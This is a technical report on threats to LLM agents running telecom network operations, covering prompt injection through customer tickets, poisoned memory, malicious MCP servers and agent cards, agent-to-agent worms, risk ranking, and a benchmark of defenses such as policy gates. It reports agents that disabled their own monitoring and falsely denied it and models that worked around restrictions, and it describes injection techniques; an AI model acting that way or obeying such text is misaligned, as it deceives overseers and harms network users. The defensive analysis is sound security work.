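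In A2A, a client can confirm from the signature on an agent card that the card came from the domain it names, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The card can also require separate permissions for each skill. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that a client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization that signed the card, even when the signature is valid.

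A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that A2A messages contain no user or client identity because the protocol leaves identification to the web connection. If the operations agent reads a customer's ticket and then sends a task to the transport agent, the transport agent can verify that the operations agent sent it, but it can't tell that a customer's words prompted the task unless the operator adds that information. A2A also labels whoever starts an exchange as the "user", even when that is another agent.

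### A tool with more permissions than the task needs

If the operations agent's account belongs to O1's broad network-management group, a hostile ticket that the agent reads while adding one access rule for a scanner could cause it to make changes unrelated to scanners.

Developers can easily give an agent too much authority by grouping tools for convenience. In the experiment by Garigipati and colleagues, the execution agent needed only to start one function, but its tools also let it stop, restart, reconfigure and scale functions. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a live network, a false report that the AMF had stalled could lead the agent to restart it, which might interrupt service for every phone the AMF was handling.

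MCP's process for granting extra permissions can also undo the protection of a narrow starting permission. When an agent calls a tool without the right permission, the server can refuse and name the one required. The agent's software may then request a new token that combines this permission with all the earlier ones. This helps with long tasks whose needs change, but the agent's authority grows as it works. If the hostile ticket leads a read-only agent to call the tool for slice shares, the server will refuse and the software may request write access. The protection then depends on the authorization server. If it grants anything the account is eligible for, the narrow starting permission only delays the attack by a few messages. MCP allows an agent that runs on its own behalf to give up instead of requesting more access, which seems the safer default for unattended network operations.

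The confused deputy problem can recur here. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes MCP servers that forward requests to another company's service under one fixed client identity. Under certain settings, a malicious client can exploit a user's remembered consent to obtain access the user never approved. An operator that puts a shared MCP server in front of a vendor's management system would need to check for this vulnerability.

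### Poisoned memory and reference documents

Many agents save notes for use in later sessions, so a hostile ticket can still influence an agent after the ticket is closed. For example, the operations agent might resolve the complaint about slow uploads and save a note that the priority slice at the port is unused. Three weeks later, a different engineer asks about congestion, and the agent retrieves the note. The later session contains no customer text, and the note looks like a finding by the operator's own system.

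Experiments on other kinds of agents show that this can happen. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several. In one, a web agent read instructions planted on a single product page, saved them to memory and later recalled them on other websites. In another, attackers with access to a shared document store planted entries that the agent retrieved only when a request contained a chosen phrase. The agent answered other requests as accurately as usual, so routine testing would probably have missed the attack. In a telecom network, the phrase could be the name of a site.

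Memory software can also make a doubtful claim look more reliable. To save space, it merges old notes into shorter ones, which may keep a claim but lose the limits on its use. For example, "A customer reports that the slice is unused" becomes "the slice is unused". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this loss in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model it tested. The loss led to unauthorized actions. Labeling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated them, but the label only works if every later rewrite preserves it.

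An agent's saved notes can cause harm without an attacker, because networks change and the notes go out of date. In one study, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. An operations agent might remember that a backup link has spare capacity long after another team has used it up.

If an employee or a vendor poisons a reference document, for example by adding a bad step to the standard procedure for congestion, every agent that consults the document may follow that step. Correcting the document doesn't correct the notes that agents wrote after reading it. The operator also has to find those notes, and can do so only if each one records its sources.

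### From one network domain to the next

Suppose the operations agent acts on the hostile ticket and asks the transport agent to reserve more of a fiber link for the logistics company. The transport agent receives only a short, professional request from an agent with valid credentials, so a filter that looks for suspicious customer text would find nothing.

Gajjar and Shah argue that an attack could spread much further this way. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction in a phone's crash report or a log message, telling the model to ignore its priorities and give an unknown device maximum bandwidth. They warn that because TeleMCP shares context across the radio, transport and core domains, an injection at the edge could move through the whole network. They helped design TeleMCP, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate its weaknesses, but they wrote a position paper and didn't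 test the claim.

TeleMCP's own design gives some reason for doubt. A record with only a protocol, name, time and direction has little room for a malicious sentence. The injection would need a shared field that accepts free text, or an agent that repeats the false conclusion in its own words. Each agent along the route must also accept the message and have permission to act on it. If each hand-off worked half the time, independently of the others, an attack on the radio agent would reach the core agent through the transport agent in a quarter of attempts. (The 50% is invented, and an attacker could try repeatedly.)

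Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe four such scenarios in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*. In one, a hostile ticket or log leads to the wrong slice allocation. In another, a forged agent identity leads to conflicting decisions and service disruption. Researchers have demonstrated the individual attacks in other fields, but Gaba and colleagues call the effects on a mobile network a "grounded extrapolation" that needs testbed experiments.

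The best evidence comes from general-purpose agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would run a malicious command at the request of another agent. All of them did without prompt injection, though not necessarily on every request. They appeared to apply different safeguards to other agents than to people. Ameur and colleagues cite 82.4% rather than 100%, probably from an earlier version of the same study.

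*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a complete attack chain on an isolated copy of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent in real-world use. One hostile message led an agent to copy the attacker's text into its startup file, follow it after a restart and send it to other agents. The full chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When agents forwarded a link or a file, which stayed identical at each step, the attack averaged more than four hops in tests that stopped at five. It averaged three hops when the models had to reproduce the text themselves, because the text degraded.

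Blocking the harmful command didn't always stop the attack from spreading, because some agents that couldn't carry out the command still kept the text and passed it on. In a telecom network, a read-only monitoring agent could likewise pass the instruction to an agent with more authority without doing any damage itself.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a similar attack spread more easily in fields where agents routinely hand over work as documents. In 12 of the 23 runs in which it spread, it stopped because there were no more agents to infect, so it might have spread further in larger groups. The study didn't include telecom operations, but they rely heavily on tickets, change requests and shift reports, which suggests they would be among the more exposed fields.

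The nearest telecom experiment is *Agoran* (2025), in which agents negotiated over 6G resources and some deliberately behaved badly. A separate LLM flagged hostile messages and threatened a penalty, which brought the offenders' proposals about 20% closer to the group's consensus. The experiment measured stubborn bargaining, but didn't test injection or whether attacks spread between domains.

These studies show that attacks spreading between agents are a realistic threat, but none shows an injection moving from a radio network into transport or the core. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own startup file, run commands and message new contacts. A telecom agent with two narrow tools and a fixed list of partners would be a much harder target. An operator that gives its agents shared memory, free-text messages and broad permissions would recreate most of the conditions in which these attacks worked.

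### Compromised models, tool servers and vendor agents

An attacker who controls one of the agent's suppliers can use a malicious MCP server instead of planting text in a ticket. The server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before it decides what to call. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists other methods, including hiding instructions in a tool's results, offering a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, and reverting to an older version with a known flaw after the operator has approved a newer one.

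*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a test in which two servers offer a payment tool with the same name, and the agent's software sends the call to the malicious one, which returns a convincing approval. In the running example, a fake tool for slice shares could report success and change nothing, so the agent would tell the engineer that it had fixed the congestion. MCP's token rules would stop the fake server from using its token on the real one, but they wouldn't prevent the agent from accepting the fake server's answer.

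Agent cards have similar weaknesses. Ghumare describes cards that copy a trusted agent's card but change its address, and cards whose descriptions contain instructions for the model that reads them. Checking the signature exposes an altered copy, but it doesn't help if the card's rightful owner wrote the instructions or if an attacker has taken over the owner's systems.

A compromised model is harder to isolate, because one model may run the agents in several domains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of poisoned data used to train a model that many agents depend on. It also warns that an organization can vet its own agents thoroughly and still be exposed through a tool registry or another shared service that it doesn't own.

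Some supplier failures involve no attack, and one vendor may know about a fault while another vendor's agent continues to rely on the faulty tool. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, a paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Vendor B's tool recommends antenna angles and transmission power. After a faulty model update, its recommendations drift outside the approved range, and vendor B restricts the tool within its own systems. Vendor A's agent still has valid access and continues to apply the recommendations, since no standard gives vendor B a way to pass on the warning. They estimate the damage as

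*B(t) = B₀ × (1 + r × (t − t₀))*

where *B₀* is the number of network elements affected at first, *r* is how often the agent calls the tool, and *t − t₀* is the time since the fault began. At ten calls an hour, the number affected after three hours would be 31 times the initial number. Sharma and colleagues call the formula a lower bound because one bad setting can affect others. But repeated calls about the same antenna might affect nothing new, so it could also overestimate the damage.

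One proposal is a standard record of each tool's trust status, with notifications that would reach other vendors in under a second. The proposal was evaluated only in simulation. It would work only if the tool's vendor noticed the problem and reported it honestly, and a vendor might hesitate to tell customers that its product had become unreliable.

### What a read-only agent can leak

A read-only agent can't reconfigure the network, but it may have access to some of the operator's most sensitive data. Bose and Adyapak (2026), in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models in Telecom*, point out that telecom records show both where people go and whom they contact, continuously and over long periods. Someone could use these patterns to identify a subscriber even after the operator removed the name. Ameur and colleagues add that an agent connected to core functions may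 expose subscriber data and policy rules. Network topology is also sensitive because it shows which router or fiber link an attacker could disable to cut off an area.

An agent can leak data through an ordinary reply. The logistics company could ask in its ticket which other slices share its cells and how busy they are. An agent that drafts its answer from telemetry might reveal the load on the emergency slice, which would show when crews were out on a major incident. The company only has to ask a question that the agent shouldn't answer for that customer, without including a false statement or hidden instruction.

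Tools that seem harmless can also leak data. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* describes an attack in which a malicious tool causes the agent to call a logging or analytics tool that sends data to the attacker. Even a simple lookup may reveal a subscriber's identifier to an outside vendor, if the operations agent uses that vendor's tool to find out which phone model the subscriber has.

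Information can also leak between agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that it can pass, on purpose or by accident, from agents with high authority to agents with low authority. For instance, a core-network agent might include a subscriber's location in a summary for a customer-service agent that has no right to see it. Bose and Adyapak warn that a compromised agent could direct others to retrieve sensitive logs, though they argue this without reporting an experiment. Ghumare advises against sending credentials inside A2A messages, because every agent in the chain could then read them.

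### Agents that exceed their instructions with no attacker

Agents sometimes do things that neither their users nor an attacker told them to do. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government didn't hear about the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

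In two later cases, OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI suggested excessive persistence as a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic described similar behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

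These disclosures make it unsafe to assume that an agent will stop when it meets a restriction, although none of the agents controlled a telecom network and the disclosures don't show how often a telecom agent would behave this way. Suppose the operations agent has to relieve congestion at the port, but the tool for slice shares doesn't allow it to reduce the priority slice. The agent could get much the same result by blocking some emergency devices with its access-rule tool, or by asking another agent to make the change. Each call might be permitted, even though the engineer would have rejected the outcome.

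An agent can also break a rule because its software has deleted the rule from the prompt. During long tasks, the software often summarizes earlier parts of the prompt to make room. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them. Nobody has shown that lost constraints caused the incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic. But if an engineer tells the operations agent at the start of a night shift to leave the priority slice alone, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt by morning.

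## Building and ranking the list of threats

Threat modeling is meant to answer four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, takes these questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto. The input table answers the first question for the operations agent, and the attacks and mistakes described after it partly answer the second. The operator still has to decide which problems to fix first. A threat register helps by recording the same facts about each threat, so staff can compare the threats.

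### What the published lists catch and miss

Security teams usually check their own ideas against a published list of threats. The best known is STRIDE, named after six classes of threat to software: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Liang and Zhang use it to classify threats to O-RAN.

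*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies STRIDE to an LLM-controlled ground robot. Its data flow diagram has two trust boundaries, one around the server that plans the robot's actions and one around the robot. Data crosses a boundary at six interfaces, and for each one the paper identifies which threat classes apply to the data and to the components at either end. A program can face all six STRIDE threat classes, while data in transit is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A telecom team could use the same method, with one boundary around the SMO and another around the base stations.

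Asking these questions about the arrow that carries tickets to the operations agent doesn't reveal the main problem. Nobody alters the logistics company's ticket on the way, reads it secretly or floods the channel. An engineer might still find the threat at the agent, under elevation of privilege, because a customer ends up controlling a slice share. But nothing in STRIDE indicates that a sentence in a ticket could give the customer that control. Nagaraja and colleagues file prompt injection under tampering, which makes sense only if the attacker is tampering with the agent's plan rather than the message.

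OWASP says that STRIDE and similar methods come from conventional security, and that teams must extend them or map them to AI. Its own list of 17 threats covers the ticket well. In "tool misuse", deceptive text makes an agent abuse its tools while staying within its permissions. "Intent breaking and goal manipulation" exploits the agent's failure to separate data from instructions. The list also includes overloading the human reviewer with complex requests, after which they may approve a bad change.

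Two lists from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, go into more detail about attackers' methods. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version (MITRE, 2026) lists ticketing systems as a way to get malicious prompts to an agent, and has a separate entry for false or hostile data in a source that the agent's tools read. FiGHT covers attacks on 5G, and Radle, Arnoth and colleagues (2023) describe its scope in *MITRE FiGHT* as the core, the radio interface, roaming and neighboring technologies such as O-RAN and edge computing. That scope doesn't list AI agents, but FiGHT helps describe the harm an attack causes. For example, it distinguishes between attacks that stop phones from connecting or exchanging data and attacks that disable a core service while phones keep working.

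| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP | ATLAS | FiGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Spoofing | Identity spoofing | Unsecured credentials | In scope |
| Hostile ticket | Elevation of privilege, with no hint of the method | Tool misuse and goal manipulation | Prompts planted through a public application | Only the loss of service |
| False telemetry from a real cell | Poor fit, since the sender is genuine and the message unaltered | Partly, as a compromised data source | False data in a source the agent reads | In scope as an attack on O-RAN |
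| Honest conflicting request | Only the loss of service | Poor fit | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The last row is the biggest gap. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, and Radle and colleagues make the adversary's perspective a guiding principle of FiGHT. OWASP comes closest to filling the gap with "misaligned and deceptive behaviors", which its summary table lists as possible without direct malicious input, though a later page of the guide attributes them to attackers as well as the AI. That entry covers an agent that pursues its goal in a harmful way, but an agent can also do damage by carrying out an honest request exactly as written. Operators have to add these cases themselves, and their outage records are probably the best source.

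Telecom bodies have not yet filled the gap. Ericsson wrote in February 2026 that AI security standards for mobile networks "are to be specified" by 3GPP, the O-RAN Alliance and ETSI. In the meantime, Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* refers operators to OWASP for advice on agents and recommends including agents in existing insider-threat programs. The O-RAN threat analysis that ETSI republished doesn't quite cover a customer who misleads an agent.

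GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, names six main areas of attack in its *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2026), including software flaws, weak basic security, supply chains and scams. It discusses agents separately, with other future concerns. NGMN, an alliance of operators, has published a framework for agents in mobile networks. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the framework calls for governance, observability and operational safety, and warns that the industry could fragment if its members don't agree on architectures and responsibilities. These are conditions for safe deployment, so a team would still need to work out the threats.

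A team securing the operations agent therefore needs several threat catalogs. Nagaraja and colleagues also needed several for their robot, and used one for conventional attacks, one for attacks on machine learning and one for attacks through language. They found that all three kinds of attack could occur at the same interface, and they merged entries where the catalogs overlapped.

### Four entries in the register

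Each entry in the operator's register needs seven facts. The attacker and the writable input come from the map. The assumption broken is something the designers wrongly took for granted, and it often suggests where to put a control. The action reached is the change in the network, and the service harm is what users experience as a result. The last two are the existing controls and the risk that remains despite them.

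The entries below cover the operations agent and the network around the port. The stolen credential is the login of an engineer who can change settings across the region. In the fourth entry, the engineer promises the logistics company extra capacity for the evening, unaware that earlier guarantees have already used it up.

| Field | Stolen credential | Hostile ticket | False telemetry | Honest conflicting request |
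|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An intruder | The logistics company | A partner that runs some of the cells | None |
| Writable input | The management system itself | The ticket's text | Load and quality reports from its cells | The typed request |
| Assumption broken | Whoever has the login is the engineer | A ticket only describes a problem | An authenticated cell reports honestly | An authorized request fits existing promises |
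| Action reached | Any change the engineer may make | A smaller share for the priority slice | Capacity moves to the wrong slice | The cells promise more than they have |
| Service harm | A regional outage | Emergency crews lose capacity | Slow service for nearby subscribers | Slow service for ordinary subscribers |
| Existing control | Limited permissions, login monitoring | Customer login and encryption, which don't stop it | Authentication, which doesn't stop it | Review by a colleague, if the agent only proposes |
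| Remaining risk | Anything the account can do before staff lock it | Anything the agent's tools can do to the slice | A gradual loss that looks like normal demand | Conflicts the reviewer doesn't know about |

A full register would be much longer, because most inputs can lead the agent to use either of its tools. The team can keep it manageable by merging entries that have the same broken assumption and the same action. For example, a false statement in a ticket and one in a caller's display name could share an entry. A ticket that leads the agent to open an access rule needs its own entry, because the harm and the remedy are different.

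### How bad a wrong configuration can get

The worst cases on record, such as AT&T's February 2024 outage, involved no attacker and no LLM. The FCC found in its full report that July that the outage had affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls. AT&T undid the faulty change in about two hours, but took at least twelve hours to restore full service because so many devices tried to register again at once that they overwhelmed the systems that handle registration.

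On July 8, 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, lost service for about 26 hours. Canada's telecom regulator commissioned a report on the outage from the consultancy Xona Partners, which published its summary in 2024. Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade when staff removed a filter from the configuration of some routers. The filter had limited the routing information that reached the core of the network. Without it, too much of this information reached the core routers and overloaded them.

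Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because its management network depended on the core that had failed, so engineers couldn't reach the equipment they needed to examine. Many of them also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. An operator should therefore estimate the time to reverse a change from when staff notice the problem to when service returns, since entering the command that undoes it can be a small part of that time.

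The filter was an access list, the same general kind of configuration the operations agent edits with its second tool. If that tool can edit only a few rules around the port, an error is unlikely to spread far. If it can also edit lists on the routers that feed the core, the register should list a nationwide outage as possible, even if the engineers intend the tool only for scanners.

The Rogers case also shows how a risk score can mislead. The company had rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well. Past success may be a reason to expect fewer errors, but not to expect less damage from the next one. An operator that scores likelihood and severity separately is less likely to make this mistake with an agent that has worked well for months.

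If all 12 million customers lost service for the full 26 hours, the outage caused roughly 312 million lost user-hours at most. That is more than three quarters of the 402 million user-hours that European operators lost to human error in 2024.

### Has anyone attacked an LLM agent in a live telecom network?

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an attacker manipulating an LLM agent in an operator's live network. Estimates of the likelihood of such an attack therefore have to draw on other industries and on experiments.

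Stolen credentials have the strongest record of use in real attacks. Cisco's security researchers reported in 2025 that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that broke into several large US carriers, had mostly used valid logins to get into the carriers' Cisco equipment. GSMA lists weak basic security as a main area of attack, along with "pre-positioning", in which an intruder gains a foothold for later use. Capacity's *GSMA’s Samantha Kight* (2026) adds that attackers now spend longer inside networks before they strike.

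ATLAS rates the evidence for each technique for attacking AI systems, using ratings introduced in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if testers have made it work on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe a filter for sorting the list by rating and say that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

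| Technique in ATLAS | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding unsecured credentials | Realized |
| Direct prompt injection | Realized |
| Using an agent's tools to steal or destroy data | Realized |
| Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated |
| Planting prompts through a public application, such as a ticketing system | Demonstrated |
| Putting false or hostile data in a source the agent's tools read | Feasible |

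The ratings support placing the stolen credential above the hostile ticket in likelihood, but they don't measure how often an attack happens, since a single real case is enough for a rating of Realized. The ratings can also lag behind events. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes as only Feasible, although its entry cites a report that a fake video call cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. So a low rating for false data is weak evidence that attackers won't use it.

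FiGHT similarly rates its techniques as theoretical, proof of concept or observed. According to the project's page, *FiGHT*, only a minority are based on real-world observations. There is little public evidence about attackers for 5G as a whole, so it isn't surprising that there is none for one new component.

News about AI in cyberattacks can also be misleading. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK, MITRE's main catalog of attackers' behavior. The attackers used AI as a tool, which suggests that intruders may now work faster or need less skill. That matters for the threat from the stolen credential, but it isn't evidence that anyone can deceive an operator's agent.

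The lack of reported attacks on telecom agents is weak evidence that the risk is low. Few operators let agents apply changes, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack through a hostile ticket might also go unnoticed, because the logs would show an authorized agent making a permitted change. An operator that did notice an attack might not disclose it.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Let *N* be the number of years that such agents have run, added up over all of them, and let *q* be the chance that a successful attack becomes public. If each agent suffers *λ* independent successful attacks a year, the chance of no public report is

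*P(no report) = exp(−λNq)*

This probability falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/(*Nq*), so higher rates would be hard to reconcile with the lack of public reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents have run for ten years in total and that one successful attack in four becomes public. The limit is then 1.2 successful attacks per agent per year, so ten years of operation without a public report would be compatible with one successful attack a year on every agent.

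The lack of reports is some evidence about large attacks. An outage on the scale of AT&T's or Rogers's would be almost impossible to hide, and regulators would investigate the cause. For such an attack *q* is close to 1, so the same ten years would limit the rate to about 0.3 per agent per year. That limit is still far too high to be reassuring, and lowering it would take many more years of operation without such an attack.

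### Ranking the four threats

The O-RAN threat analysis defines risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and uses a matrix to combine a severity rating with a likelihood rating. This is quick, but it can give the same rating to a short outage for a million people and a long one for a thousand. For the four entries, it's more informative to estimate the user-hours that each threat would cost in an average year:

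*R = f × n × (d + r)*

Here *f* is the number of times a year that the harmful change takes effect, *n* is the number of users affected, *d* is the hours until staff notice and *r* is the hours from then until service returns. The values below are illustrative. The 12 hours for the stolen credential match the length of AT&T's outage, and the rest are guesses that an operator would replace with figures from its own records. For simplicity, an hour of slow service counts the same as an hour with no service.

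| Threat | Users | Hours to detect | Hours to reverse | Times a year, propose | Times a year, apply | User-hours a year, propose | User-hours a year, apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | 100,000 | 1 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| False telemetry | 500 | 48 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Honest conflicting request | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
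| Hostile ticket | 400 | 24 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

When the agent can only propose changes, a stolen credential ranks first by a wide margin. It is the rarest of the four threats, at once in 20 years, but it affects far more people than the others. When the agent applies changes itself, a conflicting request made in good faith moves from third place to first.

The order changes because the human reviewer catches some threats more often than others. The table assumes that the reviewer approves one in ten of the conflicting requests, a quarter of the changes based on hostile tickets and four fifths of those based on false telemetry. Without the reviewer, all of them take effect, so the threat from conflicting requests grows by a factor of ten, but the threat from false telemetry grows by a factor of only 1.25. Human approval offers little protection against false telemetry because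 a reviewer who sees the same false numbers as the agent will usually agree with it.

Small changes in the estimates would alter which threat ranks first at the apply level. If honest conflicts happened fewer than 15 times a year, the stolen credential would stay first. It would tie for first if thieves succeeded once in 15 years instead of once in 20. The tenfold growth is more robust because it depends only on how many bad requests the reviewer used to stop. An operator can measure that before giving the agent more authority by recording how often staff reject its proposals and why.

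The hostile ticket ranks last at both levels, which seems wrong for an attack on the emergency services. It ranks there because user-hours count a paramedic's lost connection the same as anyone else's. If the operator counted each hour lost by an emergency worker as ten ordinary hours, the ticket would account for 25,000 weighted user-hours lost a year at the propose level, putting it second, and 100,000 at the apply level, putting it first. The right weight depends on how much managers value emergency communications, and they should make that judgment openly, because omitting the weight has the same effect as setting it to one.

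Some harms don't appear in user-hours. If the agent reveals when ambulance crews are busy or changes an access rule to let in an outsider, every phone keeps working and *R* is zero. These threats need a separate ranking, perhaps by how many people's data is exposed and for how long.

The table also holds some things constant that would probably change. At the apply level, the agent's tools need a credential that can change the network, and attackers could steal it. MITRE notes that developers often leave agents' credentials in poorly protected configuration files for convenience. Attackers might send more hostile tickets once they learned that nobody reviews the result. Staff may also take longer to notice a bad change that none of them approved, which would raise *d* for every threat that passes through the agent.

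## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Suppose the hostile ticket has gotten past defenses such as PromptGuard and telemetry sanitizing, and the model is now working from the false premise that no emergency crews use the priority slice. The operator can still prevent or limit the harm with controls that act on the proposed change and don't depend on the model's reasoning.

### Seven ways to run the same agent

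*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) compares seven ways of running an agent for network operations, using 130 scenarios. In each, a model receives an operator's task and one artifact, such as a ticket, and chooses a single tool call. Forty scenarios are harmless. Another 40 contain a weak attack, which is a blunt order to ignore policy or skip approval. A further 40 contain a strong attack that imitates normal business, for example by falsely claiming that a manager has approved the change or that a vendor requires it at once. In the last ten, a trusted record confirms that a configuration change is legitimate.

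The model has six mock tools. Three of them read measurements, logs and procedures, one shows the network's topology, one opens an incident ticket, and one applies a configuration change. The unsafe actions are configuration changes without approval and, in a few scenarios, topology queries that would expose sensitive information.

With no defense, the software executes whatever the model chooses. Three defenses change only the prompt. A safety prompt tells the model that artifacts are untrusted and that configuration changes need verified approval. Self-Reminder repeats this message after the artifact, and Spotlighting puts the artifact between markers that label it as untrusted data. In a second LLM check, the same model reviews the proposed call without seeing the artifact. A blanket block switches off the configuration tool. A policy gate, which is a fixed program outside the model, allows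 a configuration change only if a trusted record shows that it was approved.

Three small open models each faced the 80 attacks once, for 240 runs per setting. The table shows how often the final action was unsafe, excluding two runs with the safety prompt that gave unusable output.

| Setting | All attacks | Weak | Strong | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
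| Safety prompt | 25.6% | 13.4% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 21.7% | 10.8% | 32.5% | 56.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | 8.3% | 28.3% | 48.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Second LLM check | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 28.8% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Blanket block | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results differed widely between models. With Spotlighting, 39 of the 44 unsafe actions came from Qwen and only one from Llama, although the two models are about the same size and read the same prompts. An operator that relied on the 18.3% average would greatly underestimate Qwen's rate of unsafe actions and overestimate the rate for the other two. The results of the second LLM check also depend on the model, because each model judges its own proposals. Qwen let 23 unsafe actions through, Mistral one and Llama none. Larger current models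 would probably follow the safety prompt more often, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

The blanket block's remaining 5% consists of 12 topology queries, because the block disables the write tool but not the read tool. It also stopped all 30 runs of the legitimate changes (ten scenarios with three models). The agent completed all 30 with no defense, with the safety prompt, and with the gate. Shayoni and colleagues didn't run the other three settings on these changes, so we don't know how many legitimate changes those defenses would block. The second LLM check could block many, because it doesn't see the approval record and can't tell an approved change from an unapproved one.

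### What the gate checks, and why it scored zero

Suppose the hostile ticket leads the model to propose new slice shares through the configuration tool. The gate first confirms that the tool exists and that the call has the required arguments. It then looks up the trusted record and allows the change only if all of these hold:

1. The change has approved status.
2. Its maintenance window is open.
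3. The record names the same tool and the same device as the call.
4. The proposed configuration matches the approved one.
5. The record includes a change request number.

If any check fails, the gate blocks the call and substitutes a harmless action, preferably fetching logs. The gate never reads the ticket, so any mention there of a manager's approval has no effect on it.

The models were just as deceived with the gate as without it. The gate blocked 82.5% of their proposals, the same share that were unsafe with no defense. It also scored 99.2% for useful actions, but most of that score comes from the log fetches it substituted for blocked proposals. The undefended models took a useful action in 40 of the 240 runs, and adding the 198 blocked proposals gives the gate's total of 238. Counting the substitutes as useful is defensible because fetching logs is a reasonable first step in a diagnosis,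 but the operator would still have a fault to fix and an agent deceived by the attacker.

The unsafe rate of zero follows largely from the benchmark's assumptions. Attackers can't alter the approval records, and no attack scenario has a valid record for the harmful change, so a correctly programmed gate must block every unapproved configuration change, whichever model proposes it. Shayoni and colleagues give a 95% upper bound of 1.58% for the unsafe rate, but that calculation treats the runs as random draws. They acknowledge that the zero rate holds only if the records are trustworthy. An operator's real risk depends on how often its records are wrong or out of date, which the benchmark doesn't measure. In a separate test, the gate allowed ten valid records and blocked 90 with errors such as an expired window or the wrong device, which confirms that the code follows its rules.

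If the records are sound, an attacker who fully controls the model can still make it apply an approved change at a bad time within the window, perhaps before the engineers on site are ready. That is much less dangerous than being able to write any configuration.

A gate adds almost no delay. *NOMOS* (2026) measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision for a gate that enforces written policies on an agent's tool calls. An LLM doing the same job needed 347 extra model calls over 250 simulations.

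The designer also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) lets the call through if the gate has an error, to avoid blocking legitimate work. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires the call to be refused whenever the policy is unavailable. Refusal is the safer default for network changes, but it could block urgent repairs during an outage, when the change records may be unreachable. Engineers therefore need a way to make emergency changes without going through the agent.

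An operator can also undermine the records by accident, for example by letting the operations agent open its own change requests and fill in the device and configuration that the gate later compares. If the person approving the requests only skims them, a hostile ticket can determine both sides of the comparison. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that no part of a gate's policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or during setup. *NOMOS* is less strict and uses an LLM to turn the written policy into rules before the system goes live. One of its setups produced 15 rules, few enough for a person to check by hand.

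### What an approval record can't settle

The gate compares a proposed configuration with an approved one, but much of an agent's value lies in writing configurations that nobody has approved yet. If the port becomes congested at six in the evening, no record will match the agent's new slice shares, so the gate will block them and the agent will be back at the propose level.

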